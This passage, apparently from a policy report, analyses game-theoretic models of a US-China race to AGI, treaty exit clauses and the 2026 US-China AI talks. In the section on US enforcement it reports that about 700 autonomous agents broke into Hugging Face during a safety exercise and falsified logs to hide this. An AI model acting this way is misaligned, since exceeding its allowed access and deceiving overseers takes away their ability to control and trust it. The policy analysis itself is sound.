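| 0.4 | 0.7 | 50 | 20 | −55 | −40 | Restraint by both |

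When the risks are lowest, racing raises a power's payoff from 50 to 80 if its partner holds back, and from −10 to 20 if its partner races. Both powers therefore race and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each by keeping the agreement.

In the stag hunt, a power that races against a restrained partner lowers its own payoff from 50 to 20, because the added danger outweighs the prize. If the partner races, racing is the better reply (−25 rather than −40). A power therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its partner will too. An agreement could succeed just by convincing each government that the other meant to keep it.

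When the risks are highest, racing each other is so dangerous for the two powers that each would rather let the other race alone (−40 rather than −55). Both hold back, even without an agreement.

Other values produce a game known as chicken, in which each power hopes the other will give way. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, a power still gains by racing when the other holds back (80 rather than 50), but it does better to hold back if the other races (−10 rather than −25).

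These cases differ only in their estimates of risk. With these payoffs, a power gains by cheating on a restrained partner if racing alone has less than a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two analysts who agree about how ruthless governments are can therefore disagree about whether those governments would keep an agreement, because one thinks the technology is more dangerous. A power would also want to cheat, even with the risks of the stag hunt, if it expected only 10 from the agreement instead of 50.

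### Arguments about which game it is

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. The model assumes that exactly one country will succeed and that both hold the same beliefs about benefits and risks.

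Countries are more likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may still accelerate, as in a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the dangers that allows them to coordinate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, adds existential risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

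Many supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if these beliefs are true, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that a state that cares most about survival should prefer joint restraint, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

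In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same conclusion by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
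| With doubts about the winner's dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A race that every party joins is less valuable because it would increase several separate risks, including misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control. Making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove only one of these risks. Laws and institutions also adapt slowly, and tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use if competition keeps its developer from stopping.

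Two risks may reduce the value of racing alone. The winner might need a very large lead to dominate others, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing its models. A leader that raced through the final stages might also lose control of its own systems and so gain no dominance.

The situation is still a prisoner's dilemma after the first change. After the second, a power does equally well by racing or holding back if its partner holds back, but racing still protects it if the partner races. Only the last change gives it a reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this change by arguing that cooperation would reduce the risks and, unlike a race, need not make war more likely. They do not assess how likely states are to cooperate that much. A sceptic could therefore accept their reasoning about the dangers and still doubt that an agreement worth 5 is available.

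They also take no position on what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race. They think no state can be certain of this, and that a state that races gives its rival a stronger reason to race too.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when self-interest would favour a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states if the winner chose to race, and no chance if it chose to pause. They measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe victory, so a harm of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

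Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. When there is little uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Their formulas then give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.
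- If it costs more than 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

With more uncertainty, racing raises the chance of winning to only 68%, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They also fall if the loser gets some of the benefits of the winner's technology.

A government that took the risk of human extinction seriously would probably rate the harm far above 8.9, but the result also depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction alone is often around 5%. In the earlier example, a government that thought a lone racer had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would gain by cheating on a restrained partner unless the harm exceeded 900, nine times the value of winning. Governments that put the risk lower, or that think mainly about smaller accidents, would be in a prisoner's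 dilemma.

A difference in strength can also make the agreement fail. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2.5. By the same formulas, the frontrunner prefers to pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to add to the danger. But the laggard prefers to race even if the frontrunner pauses, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It resembles what Dodge and Hochberg fear from a treaty with China, although in this model the frontrunner would pause without a treaty.

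In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins eventually, and always safely. A real moratorium would not guarantee this, so a government might value it less than the model assumes. Each state in the model also moves only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks the agreement.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and the founding of national AI safety institutes to show that governments are becoming more worried. This is good evidence of concern among researchers and the public, but weaker evidence of how the US or Chinese government would compare a catastrophe with a victory, especially since the summits after Bletchley lost their focus on safety. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

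### Detection and the cheater's head start

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states may keep an agreement if each expects the other to notice cheating. In the earlier example with the lowest risks, a successful cheat gets 80. Suppose the other power discovers the cheating with probability *d*, early enough for both to race on equal terms, which gives each of them 20. The cheat can then expect

80(1 − *d*) + 20*d* = 80 − 60*d*.

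Keeping the agreement gives 50, so a government gains by cheating only while *d*, the chance of discovery, is below one half. Inspectors would not need to be nearly perfect. A 60% chance of discovery could persuade a government to keep its word even if it would almost certainly cheat when nobody was watching.

The threat behind this calculation is credible because a power that discovers cheating gets 20 if it races and −10 if it continues to hold back. Two powers have an advantage here over Barrett's many states, which would rather keep what remained of their agreement than abandon it over a defector. In a game of chicken, the threat would not be credible because the cheated power would prefer to hold back. A cheat who knew this would have little to fear from discovery.

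Discovery must also come early. Suppose the cheat keeps a lead that gives it a 70% chance of winning the race that follows. It then gets 36 after discovery instead of 20, and cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is above 68%. If the lead gives it an 87.5% or higher chance of winning, cheating is worthwhile even if discovery is certain.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares types of agreement by how much the first party to break the agreement gains. It discusses a proposal to attach a tamper-resistant processor to every advanced AI chip. The processor could report what the chip was doing or prevent it from doing forbidden work.

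In their model, an agreement is worth 1 to each of two powers, winning a race is worth *W*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If *p* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and *h* is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement is stable when

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *h* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a *W* of at most 1.5 and a *p* of at least 0.1. Neither power would then defect unless it expected at least a 74% chance of winning, and they think fast detection could keep either from expecting odds that good. But the threshold falls to 56% if winning is worth 2, as in the example above. They also acknowledge that assuming defeat is as bad as catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is, because most governments would prefer defeat by other humans to extinction.

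If *p* is above 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third when *W* is 1.5, the inequality rules out defection however large the head start. Aarne and Petrie consider this unrealistic, because a state with an overwhelming lead could slow down and take more care. (They give the limit as 1/*W*, which does not follow from their inequality.)

In their comparison, stricter technical control might make governments less willing to sign. If the chips only report what they do, both powers still have computing power they can redirect immediately. When one defects, the other can respond quickly, so the first defector's chance of winning stays close to one half. But the agreement's collapse could set off a very fast and dangerous race. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that got around the block could race while its rival's chips were still locked. Its head start could be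 much larger, particularly if a software flaw unlocked many chips at the same time.

Aarne and Petrie treat joining an agreement as a similar decision, in which one side may already be ahead. If *W* is 1.5 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the leader gains by joining only if it thinks a race has more than about a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it thinks the risk is lower, the weaker side could offer concessions to make joining worthwhile.

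### Restraint over time

In the models so far, each side chooses only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

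Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which the companies develop AI no faster than safety research allows. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's profit rises with its own capability, *β* the rate at which it falls with its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. In the simplest case, the disaster risk per unit of time is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The results are then as follows:

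- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

For example, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 when *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. Both boundaries fall as safety research speeds up, so governments could make restraint easier to sustain by funding more of this research. More patient companies are also more willing to pace if the risk grows as AI moves further ahead of safety research.

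In the middle range, two companies that both prefer pacing may still race, because neither can make the other hold back. Both can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. Secrecy weakens this threat. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company can see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. If the delay is too long, the rival can build a lasting lead before the other company responds, and pacing breaks down. When the risk of disaster is high enough, companies can sustain pacing however long the delay.

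The companies in this model care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would lose far more than profit in a disaster, which should make it more willing to hold back. But a company that falls behind in the model keeps part of its income and can catch up, while a government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate it would find waiting much more dangerous.

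### When knowing more makes a race worse

Information has the opposite effect in the early model of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can win by taking less care. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets 1, and if it does not, disaster follows and every team gets 0. The payoff from a rival's success depends on how hostile the teams are, from 1 if they do not mind who wins to 0 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

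For two fully hostile teams whose capabilities vary over the same range as their safety levels, the model gives a 50% risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The risk rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. If the teams are less hostile, and each values a rival's success half as much as its own, the risk for two uninformed teams falls from 50% to zero.

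Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves no room for an agreement, so it doesn't show that transparency between rival powers would be dangerous under one. Its teams cannot promise to be careful or respond when a rival is careless, so they can use information only to judge how hard to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can use information to see that its rival has sped up, and respond. Together, the two models suggest that inspectors should tell each power whether the other is complying, but reveal as little as possible about how close the other is to a breakthrough. This would be difficult because evidence about large training runs tends to show both.

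### Governments that disagree about the risk

In the RAND model, both countries hold the same beliefs, and Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how much harm a catastrophe would do. Real governments may disagree widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even actors who try to behave responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious may determine what happens. Some might also knowingly risk a catastrophe to avoid defeat.

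In the earlier example, suppose one power believes the risks are 0.1 and 0.2, while the other believes they are 0.4 and 0.5. The less worried power thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and wants to race whatever its partner does. The more worried power thinks it is in a stag hunt and would gladly keep the agreement with a partner it trusted, but it expects the other to race, so it races too.

Greater fear does not necessarily help. If the more worried power believes the risks are 0.4 and 0.7, it prefers to hold back even while the other races. A less worried rival that knows this can cheat openly and still expect 80, so even perfect detection would not deter it. A very worried power would therefore need some way to punish cheating other than joining the race.

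This objection seriously weakens models in which cooperation is stable because catastrophe would be terrible for everyone. For cooperation to hold, each state must believe this and believe that the other does too. Governments can bring their beliefs closer together by sharing evidence of accidents or studying the risks jointly, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development. But each has a reason to doubt what the other says, because a government that planned to cheat would also say it was frightened.

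### Governments that are not of one mind

Leaders may break an agreement even when keeping it would be better for their country. Those who face elections may care more about a short-term advantage than about a danger that could arrive after they leave office. Suppose a country that races alone has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Cheating while its partner keeps the agreement is worth 70 to the country, minus 30 for the expected harm. The result is 40, less than the 50 it gets from the agreement. A leader who gives the expected harm only half its weight would value cheating at 70 − 15 = 55, more than the agreement's 50, and might therefore cheat.

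Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out such domestic contests. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies' choices, while Fudenberg and Koh study companies but leave out governments. In reality, a company might press its government to leave an agreement, or secretly break the rules while its government tries to keep them.

Internal division can also protect an agreement. A leader who wants to cheat needs the help of engineers, officials and executives, some of whom may fear the technology more than the leader does. They can refuse, delay or tell others. The simple models may therefore overstate how easily a government could cheat in secret, as well as how reliably it would follow its long-term interest. Whether division does more to protect an agreement or to undermine it probably depends on the country, and nobody has measured this for AI.

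### More than two players

Modelling two players is a reasonable simplification while the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium less attractive to each of them, and they cite a model by Armstrong and colleagues in support. In that model, going from two fully hostile teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80% when teams know nothing about capabilities, and from 67% to 83% when they have full information.

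As an exception, additional teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than haste. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. Planning a regime around this exception would be unwise, because rival laboratories usually know something about each other's progress.

Cooperation in a stag hunt also becomes harder with more players. In the two-power example, each power needed only a little more than a one-in-three chance that the other would hold back. Suppose the payoffs stayed the same but there were ten other powers, any one of which could spoil the agreement by racing. If they decided independently, each power would need to be about 90% sure that each of the others would hold back. This is one reason to keep the number of states that can build frontier AI small, and Armstrong and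 colleagues similarly recommend that rival teams merge.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that develop AI faster than they would if they coordinated, partly because each wants to win the contest and partly because each bears only part of the harm it risks. The model's inputs are illustrations, not estimates, and come from a scenario in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest before making any other change closes most of the gap between racing and coordination.

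If the same holds for states, an agreement to share the gains from AI might reduce the temptation to cheat more than warnings about the danger would. States could share income and medical advances without making them less valuable. A military advantage is harder to share, because it is no longer an advantage once both sides have it.

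## When a major power refuses, cheats or withdraws

Stronger countries can pressure a small state that breaks an AI agreement, but no country is strong enough to do this to the United States or China. Either government could also let forbidden work resume without help from other countries, although China still depends partly on foreign chips.

The United States and China can also hurt whoever tries to punish them. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) notes that the restrictions also cut supplies to other countries. Shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

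Both are permanent members of the UN Security Council, the usual last resort against a state that violates a treaty. A state that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, can complain to the Council. If the accused is a permanent member, it can veto any sanctions against itself.

A major power's departure also removes its rival's reason to stay. Even in a stag hunt, where both powers do best if both cooperate, a power does better to race once its partner has started. States without frontier developers can keep their promises whatever the major powers do, because they give up little by doing so. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) counts 95 signatories of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of them nuclear-armed. An AI treaty could survive in the same way, with many members but no effect on frontier development.

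### Refusing, cheating, failing to enforce and leaving

A major power can refuse to join an agreement. China has long declined to enter nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeats China's explanation that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs, so three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic. A refusal is at least public, so other states can take it into account before they give anything up.

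A power that joins and cheats does more harm than one that refuses to join, because the others hold back, believing that it is doing the same. As president of Russia, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had kept a biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned such weapons. Accusations involving major powers are hard to settle. The United States now alleges that Russia is violating the convention, and Russia accuses the United States of the same.

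A government may also join in good faith but fail to make its own companies and provinces comply. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It relies on national regulators that are independent of politics and can halt training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. China has no regulators of that kind. In 2020 its securities regulator stopped the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, under pressure from the central authorities, after the company's founder had publicly criticised financial regulation. A regulator that acts under such pressure may also spare a company that the leadership wants to protect.

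Local governments might also hide violations from the national government. Chinese officials win promotion partly by bringing growth and investment to their regions, and an AI company brings both. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected industries such as steel by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitoring equipment. Local officials might do the same for a prized AI laboratory. The laboratory could also mislead both local and national governments, for instance by training several models below the compute limit and combining them into a more capable one.

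These problems have partial remedies. Local governments began to enforce the clean-air rules when Beijing bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams. International inspectors already work with Chinese agencies in the civil nuclear industry, even though those agencies answer to ministries led by the Communist Party. China would never create politically independent inspectors, but an AI agreement could ask for competent central ones instead. This would help only if the leadership wanted the rules to work.

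The United States might fail in the same way for different reasons. Its courts can hold companies to a treaty, but the companies do not fully control their systems. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. So the American government could sincerely promise that no company would exceed a limit and still be wrong.

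Sanctions make little sense against a government that is trying to comply. Money, equipment and training for its inspectors would help more. But a cheating government could also blame a disobedient province or company. Other states would find it hard to tell the two apart, and might help a cheat or punish an honest partner.

A major power can also leave a treaty lawfully. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. He said that the treaty prevented Americans from defending themselves against missiles from terrorists or rogue states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and renounced START II, a later arms treaty that had never come into force. But it also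 signed a new agreement with the United States to reduce warheads, so the withdrawal did not end arms control between them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. Years of diplomacy did not settle the dispute, and the United States lawfully withdrew in August 2019 after giving six months' notice. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build missiles that the United States could not. A similar complaint could end an AI agreement between the United States and China if a third country's AI systems came close to the most advanced.

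### Why states insist on a way out

Finke studies how an agreement to limit AI might end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute, but that some weaker AI developers have not. He also assumes that no party can technically stop another from breaking the cap, so major powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Under these conditions, Finke expects governments to demand a way to leave an agreement. Their views on AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views on most other matters, and few would promise to keep a rule for decades if they might soon consider it a mistake. He adds that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A government that can leave openly has less need to cheat in secret, and if it gives notice, the others have time to respond.

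The earlier treaties in Finke's survey nearly all have such a way out.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan, in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 (reversed) and 2003 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States, in 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
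| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | One year, after four years in force | Nobody |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | One year, after three years in force | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

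The exit terms of these treaties mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. None sets out conditions for ending the treaty for everyone once its purpose is achieved. Most of the arms treaties allow a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The departing state judges for itself whether this has happened, so the condition hardly restrains a major power. But it must give reasons, which other states may reject. Many still do not recognise North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

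Leaving out an exit clause would make a lawful exit harder but not impossible. Under the general law of treaties, a state may still leave if all the parties agree, if they meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks this could apply if a state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties had.

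Finke recommends four months' notice with the same danger in mind. If a country outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them, the parties should be free to resume their own work in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four months, so he uses that figure. This is fairly short for a treaty. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had notice periods that short or shorter.

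This calculation assumes a limit about as high as a current frontier training run, for which a newcomer would need a very large data centre. The MIRI draft sets its limit much lower, at 10^24 FLOP. If 16 H100 chips need a week for 10^22 operations, 1,600 could perform 10^24 in the same time. Those 1,600 chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025 and could fit into an existing building. Finke's reasoning would then imply a notice period of weeks, unless the parties could reliably keep chips away from outsiders. He accepts that effective monitoring of chips would change the calculation, and he would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

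A short notice period helps a party that needs to respond to an outsider, but it also gives the remaining parties less warning if the withdrawing party's real aim is to race against them. This drawback matters more between major powers. A power that already had large data centres could plan its training runs during the four months' notice and start them on the day its withdrawal took effect.

Finke recommends that the whole agreement last five years at first. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Setting the conditions later would let the parties learn more before deciding how much safety was enough. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But a major power that wanted the limits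 to end could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse the extension, all without violating the agreement.

### The American lead and the cost of stopping

How willing each power is to stop depends partly on which one is ahead and by how much. Finke uses a 2026 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch compares models using an index that combines their results on many tests. The gap at any one time may be larger or smaller than this average, and the estimate excludes unreleased models.

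China seems to be further behind in chips. In November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This was a rough judgement, and Bessent was defending his government's controls on chip exports. China might close the gap during a long agreement, since a limit on training would not by itself stop it from learning to make better chips. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If China made its own advanced chips, it would have less to lose by breaking an agreement.

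Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is close to Epoch's figure. They also think that even a worldwide pause of five years might be too short to make superintelligence safe. If so, the United States would give up its lead and gain no more than about a tenth of the time it needed. A Chinese pause alone would achieve even less, because the leading American companies would keep advancing the frontier as before. Neither government can therefore gain much safety by pausing alone, even if it is very worried.

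A joint pause would affect the United States and China differently. The United States would keep its lead in models at first, but might worry that China was catching up in chips or through secret work. China would no longer have to fear falling further behind, but would have to accept second place for now. President Trump seems to see such a pause as a Chinese attempt to hold America back. After the September 2026 summit, he told reporters that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. He also said the leaders had not spent much time on the subject.

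The lead also affects what each country could gain by cheating. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued at its previous speed, China would need about seven months to catch up and longer to get ahead, whereas if the United States cheated, its lead would grow from the first day. Slow detection is therefore more dangerous for China than for the United States, at least while the gap remains. The right to withdraw also favours the leader. If both resumed work after four months' notice, China would start from behind and with worse chips, whichever country had given notice. China might then see an agreement that the United States considered fair as one the Americans could leave whenever it suited them.

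These comparisons are too simple because they treat a lead as a fixed number of months. A follower can copy methods that have already worked, but it has nobody to copy once it draws level. A cap on compute would not stop improvements in data and algorithms, as Finke points out, so the follower could overtake the leader during the agreement without either country cheating.

A narrow gap between states can help or hinder cooperation. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far behind may race even when the leader would prefer to pause, while more equal states can sustain a joint pause if they fear a catastrophe enough. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. Both may be right, because McGuire is describing governments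 whose hope of winning is stronger than their fear of a catastrophe.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, and then none for more than two years. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China seemed to regard such talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like its past climate talks with the United States. It says the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in managing specific technological risks.

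Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the decision significant and argued that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the talks took place before the two presidents met in Washington later that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

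The two governments gave similar accounts of what they agreed to at the Washington summit. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. Wu reports that China's foreign ministry also described a channel for AI incidents and further talks in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

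The channel could be useful if an AI system caused damage that one country mistook for an attack by the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger. Neither government would have to stop any AI development to do this. McGuire thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

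Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. In the official Chinese account, carried by Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should improve communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account mentions no agreement on guardrails. On the same day, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

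Trump then gave his own version at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

These statements are compatible, because Trump can reject rules made by the whole world and still want a deal between the two leading countries. He also spoke of what they were going to do, which suggests that they intended to negotiate rather than that they had finished an agreement. The Chinese account does not confirm even that, but it also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, so the omission is weak evidence that the leaders agreed nothing. At most, the two presidents seem to have agreed to work on rules that neither government has described.

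Bessent was more specific about military uses, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how they would monitor this. They would also still have to decide what counts as a major operation. Such a promise is also much easier to make than a limit on frontier development. Bessent said that the agreement would not affect the competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

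Both governments have given reason to doubt that they would accept more. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The next day Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told the paper that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The Taiwanese political scientist Kuo Yu-jen thought that the year's summits had served Xi's aim "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp*. Kuo was speaking of relations in general, but a government that is behind in AI might also use long negotiations to catch up.

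The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Agreeing on definitions, a deadline or a method of checking compliance would show that they mean to go further. Even then, an agreement that rested on their personal relationship might not outlast their time in office. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice as presidents changed. China changes leaders less often, but it makes decisions less openly, so outsiders would have less warning of a change in policy.

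### How rivals have kept agreements

Major powers have nevertheless kept important agreements with enemies they did not trust. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty more than 31. Under START, the United States and Russia cut their nuclear forces and let each other's inspectors verify the cuts. No court or police force could enforce these treaties, and either side could leave at a few months' notice.

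Finke argues that fear of nuclear war persuaded states to accept inspections they would otherwise have considered too costly or intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke's example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons. The superpowers were slower to open their own sites. The ABM Treaty relied on satellites and other remote observation, and extensive inspections on each other's territory began only with the INF Treaty, 25 years after the crisis. Fear helped, but each side also needed a method of verification it could accept.

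The superpowers could also tolerate a little cheating. Each had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden missiles would not have let the other win a war. With AI, a secret lead might matter much more, especially if a government believes the first superintelligence would give its owner control over everyone else. An agreement that stops development well short of superintelligence would be safer in this respect, because a cheat would have further to go and the other side would have more time to notice.

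Rough equality also made limits easier to accept. By the time of the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. China, whose arsenal is much smaller, still refuses to join nuclear talks. China is closer to equality with the United States in AI models, which gives some hope, but not in chips. Under a common limit on training, the larger American stock of chips would matter little while the agreement lasted but a great deal if it collapsed. China would therefore have reason to ask for limits on chips, and the United States would be reluctant to give up its strongest advantage.

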